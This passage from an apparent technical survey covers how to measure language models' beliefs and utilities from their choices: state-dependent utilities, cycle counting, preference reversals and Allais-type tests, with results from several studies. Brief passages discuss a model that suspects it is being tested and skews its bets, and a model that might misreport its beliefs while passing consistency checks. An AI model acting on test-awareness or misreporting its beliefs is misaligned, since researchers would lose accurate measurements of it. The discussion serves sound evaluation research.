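| 70% chance of A, otherwise C | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 0.7 × (0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.7 |

Both models match the bet on dry weather with a 70% chance, although one of them believes the chance is 50%. No other choice between acts would tell them apart either, because the value of an act depends only on each state's probability multiplied by the utility of what the act gives there. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, gives the general rule. For any other set of probabilities P̃ that rules out no state, the utilities

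ũₛ = (P(s)/P̃(s)) × uₛ

give every act the same value as before. Here 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 and 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The theorem that probabilities are unique doesn't contradict this, because it considers only utility functions that are the same in every state.

Robert Aumann raised the problem in a letter to Leonard Savage, who admitted that it was serious but said he would live with it until something better came along. Tsakas illustrates it with a woman whose husband is paralyzed and may recover within a year. She would pay at most $10,000 for insurance that pays $100,000 if he stays paralyzed. If a dollar were worth the same to her either way, this would mean she gives him a 90% chance of recovering. In fact she gives him a 10% chance, but an extra dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers and they can enjoy it together.

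Some kinds of state-dependence can be detected from choices. Baccelli discusses a Mr. Smith, whose wife faces an operation that he thinks is equally likely to cure or kill her. If she died, he would become more cautious about money, so that the utility of x dollars would be √x instead of x. He can choose between a bet that pays $100 if she dies and one that pays $100 if another event occurs, which has a 10% chance and can happen only if she lives. The first bet is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5 and the second is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he picks the second. With a prize of $9, the values are 1.5 and 0.9, so he picks the first. Changing the prize therefore reveals the state-dependence. In another version, Mr. Smith would give up worldly things if his wife died and would then prefer less money to more, which violates monotonicity. But a simple change of scale, like the one from 1.4 to 0.6, cannot be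 detected from the choices.

According to Tsakas, some theorists have argued that this doesn't matter, because all the possible combinations of beliefs and utilities predict the same choices. They are right if predicting choices is the only goal, but people also want to use the beliefs themselves, for example as forecasts. Baccelli imagines an election expert who is convinced that a certain candidate will win and thinks the result would be so disastrous that money would no longer matter. The expert has no reason to bet on that candidate, so anyone who treats the expert's bets as a forecast will expect the wrong winner.

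### Finding the belief when utilities depend on the state

*On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1991) extended Savage's theory to preferences that depend on events, but the probabilities in the extended theory are not unique. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* develops another approach from Karni and Schmeidler's earlier work. This approach adds a second ranking, of lotteries over pairs of a state and a prize, such as a 30% chance of "dry weather and A" and a 70% chance of "rain and C". The two rankings have to agree about what is better within each state.

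For a language model, this means asking it to suppose that dry weather has a known probability q, and then asking whether it would rather have A if it stays dry and C if it rains, or the reverse. The model with equal utilities is indifferent at q = 0.5. The other model is indifferent when 1.4q = 0.6(1 − q), which gives q = 0.3, so A is worth 7/3 as much to it in dry weather as in rain. Its matching probability of 0.7 implied odds of 7 to 3 on dry weather. Dividing those odds by 7/3 gives even odds, so the model believes dry weather and rain are equally likely.

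*On the determination of subjective probability by choices* confirms that the Karni–Schmeidler probability can differ from Anscombe and Aumann's even when choices show no sign of state-dependence, and argues that in such cases the Karni–Schmeidler probability better describes the chooser's beliefs. Baccelli objects that the extra preferences aren't choices, since nobody can offer Mr. Smith different odds of his wife surviving. He argues that every complete solution must have this drawback.

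This drawback matters less for language models because most of the questions researchers ask them are already hypothetical. Researchers can also sometimes control the state. For example, they could use a random draw to decide whether a file contains an error, and tell the model the odds in some conversations but not in others. The model would then make real choices in both cases.

Tsakas avoids hypothetical odds by adding a second event that the chooser doesn't care about. Suppose the paralyzed man enters a drug trial without knowing it, and has an even chance of receiving the drug or a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which one he took. Bets on whether he took the placebo therefore measure her beliefs correctly if they apply only when he recovers, or only when he doesn't.

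Suppose these bets show that she would put the chance of the placebo at 25% if he recovers and at 56.25% if he doesn't. The overall chance of the placebo is 50%, and the weighted average of her two figures equals 50% only if she gives him a 20% chance of recovering in the trial. The chance that he takes the placebo and recovers is then 25% of 20%, or 5%. Dividing this by the 50% chance of the placebo gives 10%, which is the chance she gives him of recovering without the drug. The calculation assumes that she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, although Tsakas says that extra data can correct for people who don't.

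Instead of a drug trial, the second event could be whether a doctor who has predicted recovery is an expert or a charlatan. A prompt can easily include such a prediction.

### When an AI system's outcomes depend on the state

The weather in Lisbon has nothing to do with explaining a scientific concept, so it is reasonable to assume that this task is worth the same to a model whether or not it rains. The assumption is much less reasonable if the prize's usefulness depends on the outcome. A donation to flood relief, for example, does more good if there is a flood.

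The worst case is a state that determines whether the model gets the prize. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model thinks its conversation is a test, and uses a donation to charity as the prize. The model puts the chance of a test at 50% and assumes that nobody makes the donations promised in tests. The bet "a donation if this is a test" is worthless to the model, so it matches a 0% chance of the donation. The bet "a donation if this is real" matches a 100% chance, because even a promise of a certain donation counts only if the conversation is real. The two numbers add up to 100%, as coherent probabilities should, so the researcher wrongly concludes that the model is sure the conversation is real.

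Using a task as the prize avoids this, because the model has to do the task either way.

### How much a realistic number of choices can reveal

A study may collect too few choices to separate beliefs from utilities, even if each outcome has the same utility in every state. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, examined this problem with simulated choosers whose beliefs and utilities were known. The study mainly aimed to measure how closely choices follow subjective expected utility. Its measure, α, is the k of the noisy choice model when utilities are scaled so that the best outcome is 1 and the worst is 0.

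If we know the expected utilities, choices reveal α whenever some menu contains options of unequal value. If the lotteries are varied enough, choices between lotteries with stated odds also reveal the utilities, because these choices don't depend on beliefs. Helzner proves that with enough such choices we could recover both α and the utilities exactly.

Adding lotteries barely helped when the number of choices was realistic. Helzner compared 50 choices with unknown odds to a mix of 25 such choices and 25 choices between lotteries. Over 100 simulated data sets, the mix narrowed the range of plausible utilities by about 0.8% and did not detectably reduce the average error. Increasing the number of choices with unknown odds from 25 to 50 cut the error in α by 27%.

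The choosers were very noisy, which explains much of this. Their median α was 1, and a chooser with that α picks the best outcome over the worst only 73% of the time, even when both are guaranteed. On a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, only the middle of the three outcomes had an unknown utility. Even if all 25 lottery questions had compared that outcome with a gamble of nearly equal value, the standard error of its utility would have been about 0.4. With α = 11, it would have been about 0.04. Helzner also didn't design the lotteries to measure the middle outcome's utility, and suggests that future tests compare it with lotteries between the best and worst outcomes, as the probability-equivalent method does. So the result is a warning about noisy choosers and badly chosen lotteries, but doesn't count against measuring utilities with lotteries in general.

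Helzner then applied the measure to two older models, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They chose which insurance claims to investigate and which urns to bet on, with about 300 choices at each of five temperatures. GPT-4o's α fell as the temperature rose in both tasks, from 110 at temperature 0 to 52 at temperature 1.5 on the urns. Claude's α showed no clear trend, but on the insurance claims the study could reliably detect only changes at least about 1.5 times as large as GPT-4o's, so Claude may well respond in the same way.

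A high α in these tasks is weak evidence that an AI model has sensible beliefs. The statistical model had at least 64 free parameters for beliefs, but the tasks provided only 29 independent comparisons, so no amount of data from these tasks could determine the beliefs. An AI model that avoided urns with unknown contents could still get a high α, because the fit could assign it pessimistic beliefs about those urns. Helzner accepts this and uses α only to compare results within the same design.

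### The costs implied by medical decisions

A researcher can also ask the model for its belief directly and use the answer to work out its utilities. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* with GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. They described patients who might have heart disease, diabetes or one of two childhood conditions. The model gave the probability that the patient had the condition in one conversation, and decided in another whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer.

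If the probability of illness is p, diagnosing the patient has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false positive. Ruling the condition out has an expected cost of p times the cost of a false negative. Leaving deferral aside, a model that switches from one to the other at p = 0.2 is acting as if a false negative costs four times as much as a false positive. This inference depends on the model's stated probability matching its actual belief. If the stated probability is 0.2 but the model believes 0.4, the same decisions imply a ratio of only 1.5.

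Yamin and colleagues found the costs that best explained each model's decisions, then counted how often a decision was the best one given those costs and the model's stated probability. They repeated the count with the costs the model said it would use. They also had each model make the decisions again with its own probability included in the prompt.

| Model | Costs the model states | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, with its probability in the prompt |
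|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The models generally exaggerated how much worse they treat a false negative than a false positive. Fitted costs have an advantage in this comparison because the researchers chose them to match the decisions. That could explain the small gap for Llama, but can hardly explain the jump from 24% to 82% for GPT-5 at minimal reasoning. High scores can also be misleading, because in some conditions the models deferred almost every time. A low cost of deferral perfectly fits a model that always defers, even if the model isn't weighing anything.

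The results in the last column are a problem for the matching method. Putting the models' own probabilities in the prompt gave them no new information about the patient, yet it made them more decisive, as if they had become more averse to deferring. The matching method compares a bet without stated odds to a lottery with stated odds and assumes that the model values outcomes the same way in both, but in these medical tasks, stating a probability changed the values the models appeared to have.

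Telling the models which costs to use only partly worked. The implied costs usually moved in the right direction, but for GPT-5 they moved the wrong way in 12.5% of cases at high reasoning and 25% at minimal reasoning.

Random errors in the stated beliefs made little difference to the fitted costs. When the researchers added noise that shifted beliefs by about 10% on average, the typical cost ratio changed by at most 2.5%. Consistent errors could matter much more, because they don't cancel out over many patients as random errors largely do. For example, if a model always stated half the probability it acted on, the fitted costs would be badly wrong.

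### Whether stated probabilities predict actions

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin and colleagues used the same models and medical conditions to test whether the stated probabilities could be the beliefs behind the decisions. The tests require no assumptions about the models' preferences. If a model's stated probability includes all its information about whether a patient is ill, its decision should not improve predictions of illness beyond what the stated probability provides. Higher stated probabilities should also shift decisions towards options that are better if the patient is ill.

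All 16 combinations of model and condition failed the requirement that decisions add no information beyond the stated probability. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true condition by about 5–6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. The decisions mostly moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose, but Llama's decisions on childhood fever were a clear violation.

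These failures could come from noise in the models' answers rather than from models hiding what they believe. When Yamin and colleagues asked for the same probability repeatedly, the answers typically varied by about 0.1. If a single answer is a noisy report of a belief, the decision can add information because it is another noisy report of the same belief. Passing the tests wouldn't prove honesty, because a sophisticated model could misreport its beliefs and still pass.

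In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) allowed for noise by treating every answer as an imperfect sign of one underlying belief. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they used 16 prompts to ask for probabilities or decisions. They then inferred a single number for the case from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

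For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80–95% of pairs of cases correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Allowing two underlying numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. A single stated probability did over 90% as well as a belief inferred from all the other answers. Weaker models were much less predictable, and their stated probabilities predicted their behavior less well.

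A stated probability can rank cases well and still be wrong as a number, so Smolin and Wilder also checked the probability at which each model switched decisions. They described the same decision in three ways: they told the model to act if the probability was above one third, told it that a false negative was twice as bad as a false positive, or offered it a bet that won two points or lost one. A model that maximizes its expected points should switch at one third in all three. Weaker models switched at different probabilities depending on the description, and often needed a higher probability to take the bet. These differences largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they examined. However, the bets were only for points, so the results don't show what happens when a model cares about the prize.

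A model's belief can also change as it reasons. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several separate lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for the probability many times after each one. About half of the variation in the answers came from which line of reasoning the model had written. If a researcher measures a belief in one conversation and a choice in another, the two may disagree partly because the model reached a different view in each. Asking for both after the same reasoning avoids this, but the model may then adjust its choice to fit the probability it has just stated. It is safer to copy the reasoning into two conversations and ask one question in each.

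For capable models, the stated probability is also a useful check on the matching method. The model that thought dry weather and rain were equally likely, but cared more about A in dry weather, would match the bet on dry weather with a 70% chance, yet say 50% if it answered a direct question honestly. This disagreement would give the researcher a reason to ask what the model would choose if the weather had known odds. It would not prove that the model's utilities depend on the weather, since the stated number might be wrong.

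## Testing for cycles and for effects of wording, order and question type

Expected utility theory assumes that the chooser has a stable ranking, so researchers need to check for one before they test anything else. Suppose a model prefers A to B when both are certain, but prefers a 10% chance of B to a 10% chance of A, which appears to violate independence. If the model also switches from A to B when researchers swap the order of the options, the reversal may come from the order rather than the lotteries.

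Six tests can catch such problems. To interpret the results, we need to know how a model would score if it flipped a coin for every answer (and, in the last test, named prices at random):

| Test | Questions | Perfectly consistent chooser | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped labels | A or B, then the same pair with places exchanged | Same winner every time | Same winner 50% of the time |
| Identical options | A or A | Even split | Even split |
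| Dominated option | A or something worse than A in every respect | Better option every time | Better option 50% of the time |
| Third option | A or B, then A, B or something worse than both | Odds of A to B unchanged | Odds unchanged |
| Triples | A or B, B or C, A or C | No cycles | Cycles in 25% of triples |
| Choice and price | A or B, then a price for each | Chosen option always has the higher price | Chosen option has the lower price 50% of the time |

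Choosing at random gives a perfect score on the identical-options and third-option tests. A good result on them therefore means little unless the model also picks the better option when one is clearly better.

### Identical options and swapped labels

Buchanan and Foster ran the first five tests on their twelve models, with portfolios described by an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how much the return varies. For the test with identical portfolios mentioned earlier, they used 170 portfolios and scored the answers as

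1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B))

An even split scores 1, and putting all the probability on one letter scores 0. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1, including GPT-4o (0.009) and Claude 4.6 Sonnet (0.000). Llama 3.1 8B had the highest score, 0.836. Estimating the probabilities from only ten answers would lower a fair coin's average score to about 0.75, but this sampling error can't explain scores near zero.

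Swapping two options usually changes both their positions and their letters, so the test doesn't show which change affected the model's choice. Buchanan and Foster also tried randomly chosen labels and found no meaningful difference, which suggests the letters are not the cause.

As they point out, the bias is harmless when the options are identical, because the model gets the same portfolio either way. They corrected for it in the other tests, where it could change the choice.

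### Dominated options and a third option

In the dominance test, one portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower standard deviation than the other. All twelve models got a perfect score; random choices would score 0.5. The test is easy because one portfolio is better on both measures, and a model passes whether it favors that portfolio 51% or 99% of the time. A risk-seeking chooser could also prefer the other portfolio without being inconsistent.

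A cleaner version uses lotteries. If a model prefers A to C, it should prefer a 60% chance of A to a 50% chance of A when both otherwise give C. A model that fails this test is not ready for questions about probability equivalents.

Menu independence means that adding an option doesn't change the relative odds of choosing the others. Economists usually call this independence of irrelevant alternatives, which differs from the independence axiom for lotteries. Buchanan and Foster asked about two portfolios and then added a third that was worse than both. Their score is 1 if the odds between the original two stay the same, and 0.5 if they change by a factor of three. The models scored between 0.122 (Gemma 4 31B) and 0.920 (Llama 3.1 8B), and half scored below 0.55.

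A score of 0.122 corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 15. If a model chooses A over B 99.99% of the time, a change of that size against A lowers the figure to about 99.85%, which is barely noticeable. If it chooses A 60% of the time, the same change lowers the figure to about 9%. This is why, as Buchanan and Foster point out, instability in the strength of models' preferences becomes visible only near indifference. This instability is a problem for measuring utilities because a probability equivalent is by definition a point of indifference.

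The scores can be misleading when we compare models, because they depend on how steadily each model chooses. We can convert the change in odds to utility by taking its logarithm and dividing by k. For Gemma 4 31B, with k = 1.482, a 15-fold change in odds corresponds to about 1.8 percentage points of expected return. For Llama 3.1 8B, a score of 0.920 means the odds change by a factor of only 1.17, but its k is 0.039, so the change corresponds to about 4.1 points. These figures are rough because the scores are averages over many menus. Still, Llama, which has the best score, appears to change its valuations more than Gemma, which has the worst.

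Buchanan and Foster suggest that position bias explains both weak results, because models that do badly with identical options also tend to do badly with a third option. But the correlation between the two scores across the twelve models is only about 0.24. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.797 with identical options and 0.327 with a third option, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0.000 and 0.802.

### Counting cycles

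Three options, A, B and C, form three pairs. With two possible answers for each pair, there are eight patterns of answers, and two of them are cycles (A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse). Random answers therefore form a cycle a quarter of the time.

With more options, there is no need to check every triple. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one option beats both of the others. So if option i beats wᵢ of the n options, the number of cycles is

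n(n−1)(n−2)/6 − Σᵢ wᵢ(wᵢ−1)/2

The first term is the number of triples, and the second is the number without a cycle. If four tasks win 3, 1, 1 and 1 of their comparisons, one triple has a cycle (4 − 3 = 1).

*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) uses the coefficient of consistency, which is 1 minus the ratio of cycles to the largest number possible. A coefficient of 0.5 is no better than chance for five options but well above chance for thirty, because the average for random answers depends on the number of options. Five options can produce at most 5 cycles, and random answers produce 2.5 on average, which gives a coefficient of 0.5. With thirty options, the maximum is 1,120 and random answers average 1,015, which gives about 0.09.

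Some studies leave out triples that can't cycle. If a model picks B over both A and C, its choice between A and C can't produce a cycle. Buchanan and Foster score only the triples in which the first two answers form a chain, such as A over B and B over C. Random answers complete the chain correctly half the time, so the chance score is 0.5 instead of the 0.75 expected when all triples are counted.

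A model with a stable utility function can also produce cycles. For example, Low values B at only 0.2. If Low answers each of the three questions once, the noisy choice model predicts a cycle about 1% of the time with k = 5 and about 20% of the time with k = 1, although Low's utilities are the same in both cases. To find out whether the preferences themselves are cyclic, a researcher has to ask each question many times and check whether the majority answers form a cycle.

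The absence of cycles also doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. Pokharel and colleagues describe a chooser that draws a new ranking at random before each set of questions and follows it throughout. Its answers within a set never form a cycle, but its rankings in different sets are unrelated. A language model could behave like this if it answered all the questions in one conversation and kept its later answers consistent with its earlier ones. If each question were asked in a separate conversation, the same chooser would answer at random, and cycles would appear.

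Pokharel and colleagues also found that, in practice, a model can do well on one of the two kinds of consistency and poorly on the other. They had three small models decide who should get priority for housing or emergency care. Llama 3 8B was the most consistent on cycles in all four data sets. Qwen 2.5 7B produced the most similar rankings when the researchers repeated the procedure with a different sample of pairs, but it was the least consistent on cycles in three of the four data sets.

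### The money-pump argument

The usual argument against cyclic preferences is that they can be exploited. Suppose a model prefers task A to task B, B to C, and C to A, and has been assigned C. Someone offers to replace C with B if the model alphabetizes one extra word. The model agrees, then accepts a second word to replace B with A and a third to replace A with C. It now has the task it started with and three extra words to alphabetize.

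The argument assumes that each preference is strong enough to outweigh an extra word, and that the model values each task the same way whatever it held before. It also assumes that the model doesn't foresee the whole series of trades, since a model that did could refuse the first one. Finally, the model must have something to lose that carries over from one trade to the next. An agent that manages someone's money meets this condition, but a model answering questions in separate conversations doesn't. Buchanan and Foster mention the risk that a counterparty extracts wealth from the person the model is acting for.

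A model whose preferences contain no cycles can still lose money through repeated trades. If its ranking is consistent but its answers are noisy, someone can keep offering it swaps between two nearly equal options, each for a tiny fee, and it will accept about half of them.

### How often language models cycle

In Buchanan and Foster's portfolio test, four models completed every chain correctly and seven others scored at least 0.957. The results table shows 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku, although the paper's text gives 0.957 as the lowest score. All twelve models did far better than chance. But the choices may be unusually easy to keep consistent, because a model can use a fixed rule to combine each portfolio's two numbers into one.

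*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested models on a task without such a shortcut, judging which of two long answers to a question was better. It also treated triples without a chain as untestable. GPT-4o violated transitivity 4.7% of the time, Llama 4 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 15.3%. The models were again far more consistent than chance, though they were judging quality rather than expressing preferences over outcomes.

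*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tests ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 for cycles, using gambles from experiments on people. One set of gambles runs in equal steps from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Neighboring gambles have such similar chances of winning that a model may choose the larger prize, but the first and last differ enough that it may choose the better chance instead. It would then prefer each gamble to the next but the last to the first, which is a cycle. The researchers used five such sets, in both orders and six formats, for a total of 60,000 choices.

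They tested two versions of transitivity for noisy choosers. Weak stochastic transitivity says that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. The mixture model says that every answer follows some consistent ranking, but the ranking can change from one answer to the next. Any ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C, so the mixture model requires

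P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

Only 11 of 600 tests gave substantial evidence of a violation, and ten of these violations were of the mixture model. All 11 came from versions fine-tuned for chat or following instructions, and seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Wording also mattered, as six of the violations occurred in the only format that combined percentages with dollar signs.

The low number of violations is only limited evidence of consistent preferences, because a model that chose at random, with equal odds, would also satisfy both conditions. For the mixture model, its sum would be 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is below the limit of 1. A model that always picks the first gamble listed also passes, because Song and colleagues pooled the two orders, so each gamble is chosen exactly 50% of the time. Some of the models without fine-tuning may have passed only because they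 had no preference between the gambles, which could also explain why only fine-tuned models failed.

The mixture model also allows cycles in the majority answers. Suppose an AI system follows the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often. It then picks A over B two thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A, even though every answer follows a consistent ranking. The same paradox can arise when three voters with different rankings vote on pairs of candidates.

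In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue that many language models resemble this group of voters. They asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair of 50 items in each of four areas: jokes, people whom a runaway car might kill, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They used four wordings of the question, showed each pair in both orders and gave the items random labels.

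Their test is stricter than counting cycles. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C at least as often as the larger of those two frequencies. This must hold if each item has one fixed utility and the noise is the same for every item. Even with wording and order held fixed, every model violated this condition in every area by more than sampling error could explain.

A violation can occur without a cycle. If the description of C is vague, a model with a consistent ranking might pick A over B almost every time but A over C less often, even though it ranks C last. The separate variances in Mazeika and colleagues' Gaussian model allow for this, but they can't explain cycles in the majority answers. Chawla and colleagues report such cycles. In one, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman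 rather than the athlete.

In most cases, a mixture of several rankings predicted new pairs as well as or better than a single ranking, though one ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B in every area except jokes. The meaning of a mixture seems to depend on the subject. For city populations, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver 3rd in two of its inferred rankings and 41st in the most common one (it is actually 19th), which looks like confused knowledge rather than competing values. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge having no independent evidence for the inferred rankings, and that noise shared between comparisons could produce similar data.

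### Choosing and pricing

Even if a model answers choice questions consistently, it may rank the same options differently when asked to price them. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported this pattern, now called preference reversal, in people in 1971. Given a pair of bets such as a 90% chance of $10 and a 30% chance of $30, many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one.

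Suppose someone chooses the safer of two bets but prices it at $8 and the riskier one at $12. If these prices are accurate, the person is indifferent between the riskier bet and $12, prefers $12 to $8, and is indifferent between $8 and the safer bet. The person should therefore prefer the riskier bet, which contradicts the choice. A common explanation is that people focus more on the amounts of money when they set a price, and more on the chance of winning when they choose. Random errors alone can also produce reversals, but if choices were coin flips and prices were random, reversals would be equally common in both directions. In people, most reversals go in the same direction as in this example.

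Researchers can look for the same effect in a model's preferences over tasks by asking it to choose between two tasks, then measuring each task's probability equivalent and checking whether the chosen task has the higher one.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, ran a related test with money. They gave six models a description of a person's preferences and asked two types of question about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. In the first type, they asked for the most this person would pay for a single item. In the second, they gave the listed prices of two items and asked how much the second price would have to change for the person to be indifferent between them.

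A model's answers to different types of question should agree. Suppose a model says that someone would pay up to $300 for room X and $340 for room Y, and the rooms cost $200 and $260. X then leaves the person $100 better off and Y leaves them $80 better off, so Y would have to be $20 cheaper to match X. If the model instead says that Y could cost $15 more and still match X, its answers to the two types of question favor different rooms.

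Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and compared the averages for 48 pairs of offers. If the methods differed only by noise, about 5% of the comparisons would show a significant difference. The actual figure ranged from 42% for Qwen 3.6 27B to 88% for Llama 3.3 70B. Clear reversals, in which each method significantly favored a different offer, were much rarer, occurring in one of the 48 pairs for GPT-5.5 and six for Claude Opus 4.8.

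The researchers also found the dollar values that best fit all of a model's answers. The typical remaining error was 2–6% of the listed price for flights and apartments, but 19–45% for hotels. Qwen had the largest error for hotels even though it had the fewest significant differences between the two methods. Its answers may have been noisier, which would make real disagreements harder to detect.

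These are judgments about what someone else would pay, so they don't directly show what the models prefer. The test also assumes that an extra dollar matters equally whichever item the person buys, which may not hold for something as expensive as rent. Ford and colleagues didn't give the questions to people, so we don't know whether the models were less consistent than humans would be.

Their results illustrate that a model can rank options consistently but give inconsistent amounts for the differences in their value. A model's answers might put Y at $10 more than X, Z at $10 more than Y, and Z at $50 more than X. There is no cycle, but no set of dollar values fits all three answers.

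### One-off questions and games

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* found that models care less about others and the environment in games than in one-off questions. It used fifteen sets of choice questions, ten of them established instruments from research on people, to measure how three models weigh their own payoff, another person's payoff, inequality and the environment. The same models also played three games with a scripted partner: contributing to a shared fund, avoiding a shared loss, and using a resource that could run out.

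Without a persona, the models gave the other person's payoff about as much weight as their own when answering the questions, but almost no weight in any of the games. Poor planning can't fully explain the gap, because even in the last round, when there was nothing left to plan, the models earned more for themselves than their earlier answers predicted. Results from the games matched one another more closely than they matched the answers to the questions, especially on the environment and on the overall weight given to money.

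*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* pools the fifteen sets of questions into one estimate, so this result concerns whether the pooled estimate agrees with those from the games, not whether the individual sets agree with each other. The estimates also sometimes differed between games. When the instructions told models to care only about the environment, the estimated environmental weight was 0.99 in the game about avoiding a loss but 0.42 in the game about the shared resource.

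A model whose choices differ in this way may still have consistent preferences. It may care about a passive recipient but not about a partner who is also making decisions, just as a person may give to charity and still play poker to win.

### What a low rate of cycles shows

If a model's majority answers rarely cycle, a single ranking describes most of its choices among those options in that format. A cycle rate far below 25% of all triples, the rate expected from random answers, is useful evidence that the model isn't answering at random. The evidence is stronger if the options are close in value, because even a noisy chooser rarely cycles among options that are far apart.

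A ranking without cycles may still have little to do with the outcomes. A model that always picks the option with the longer description never produces a cycle, as long as the descriptions stay the same. Researchers could detect this by rewording the options, but not by repeating the original questions. Forced choices can also produce a consistent ranking by excluding answers such as "it depends".

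The absence of cycles also doesn't show how strong the preferences are, as with High and Low, whose rankings are identical. A chooser can also be transitive without maximizing expected utility. If it ranks every lottery by its worst possible outcome, it will never cycle. But it will prefer A to B when both are certain and be indifferent between a 90% chance of A and a 90% chance of B when both otherwise give a worse outcome, C. Only questions that mix the options with a common third outcome can reveal this pattern.

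## Testing whether mixing in a common lottery changes the ranking

Under the independence axiom, mixing two options with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two is preferred. Testing this takes at least two choices. The researcher asks the model to choose between two options, changes the part they share, and asks again.

### Allais's pairs

Maurice Allais published the best-known test in 1953. He used enormous sums of money, but any three outcomes will do. With tasks A, B and C, from best to worst, the test looks like this:

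| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | B for certain | A 10%, B 89%, C 1% |
| Choice 2 | B 11%, C 89% | A 10%, C 90% |

Many people take the safer option in choice 1 and the riskier one in choice 2. No utility function fits both answers. Taking the safer option in choice 1 means that

u(B) > 0.10u(A) + 0.89u(B) + 0.01u(C)

and subtracting 0.89u(B) from both sides leaves

0.11u(B) > 0.10u(A) + 0.01u(C)

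Taking the riskier option in choice 2 means that

0.10u(A) + 0.90u(C) > 0.11u(B) + 0.89u(C)

and subtracting 0.89u(C) leaves

0.10u(A) + 0.01u(C) > 0.11u(B)

which contradicts the earlier result.

To see what this has to do with independence, let G be a lottery that gives A with probability 10/11 and C with probability 1/11. In both choices, the safer option has an 11% chance of B and the riskier option has an 11% chance of G. The other 89% is the same for both options: B in choice 1 and C in choice 2. Economists call these common-consequence pairs. (A chooser that doesn't rank the options at all, but has to pick one, could also produce the pattern.)

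If u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, an expected utility maximizer takes the safer option both times if u(B) is above 10/11, or about 0.91, and the riskier option both times if it is below. Low's u(B) of 0.2 is so far below this threshold that Low would take the riskier option both times even if it weighted probabilities quite wrongly. A researcher should therefore measure u(B) first and then choose percentages that make the decision close.

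### Scaling down both options

A simpler test multiplies both chances of winning by the same number. In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. They also asked people to choose between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reports that 80% took the sure 3,000 in the first choice, but 65% preferred the 20% chance of 4,000 in the second.

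Each option in the second pair gives a 25% chance of the original option and a 75% chance of nothing. If u(0) = 0 and u(3,000) is greater than 0.8u(4,000), then 0.25u(3,000) must be greater than 0.20u(4,000). The majority's answers violate this, and economists call the pattern the common ratio effect.

Rank-dependent utility allows both patterns because it lets a chooser overweight some probabilities and underweight others. Let u(4,000) = 1 and u(3,000) = 0.85, and suppose a chooser treats an 80% chance as 60%, a 25% chance as 29% and a 20% chance as 26%. In the first pair, the chooser takes the sure 3,000, worth 0.85, over the 80% chance of 4,000, worth 0.60. In the second pair, the 25% chance of 3,000 is worth 0.29 × 0.85 ≈ 0.25, so the chooser takes the 20% chance of 4,000, worth 0.26. Allais's pairs work similarly, because such a chooser cares much more about the step from 99% to 100%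 than about the step from 10% to 11%.

Another explanation keeps independence but changes what counts as an outcome. In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026), an outcome includes what the chooser would have received from the option it turned down. Getting nothing after refusing a sure 3,000 is then worse than getting nothing after refusing a 25% chance of 3,000. If people weigh this regret heavily enough, their usual answers satisfy independence. This explanation is hard to refute with choices alone, because describing the outcomes in enough detail can make almost any reversal consistent with independence.

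A model may also fail Allais's test by so little that lotteries still measure its utilities fairly well. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) uses choices generated by cumulative prospect theory, a form of rank-dependent utility that treats gains and losses separately. These choices show Allais's pattern, but they become consistent with independence if the mixing probabilities are allowed to shift by 0.02. The paper also proves that when such an adjustment is enough, some expected utility function is close to the chooser's own.

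### Noise that looks like a violation

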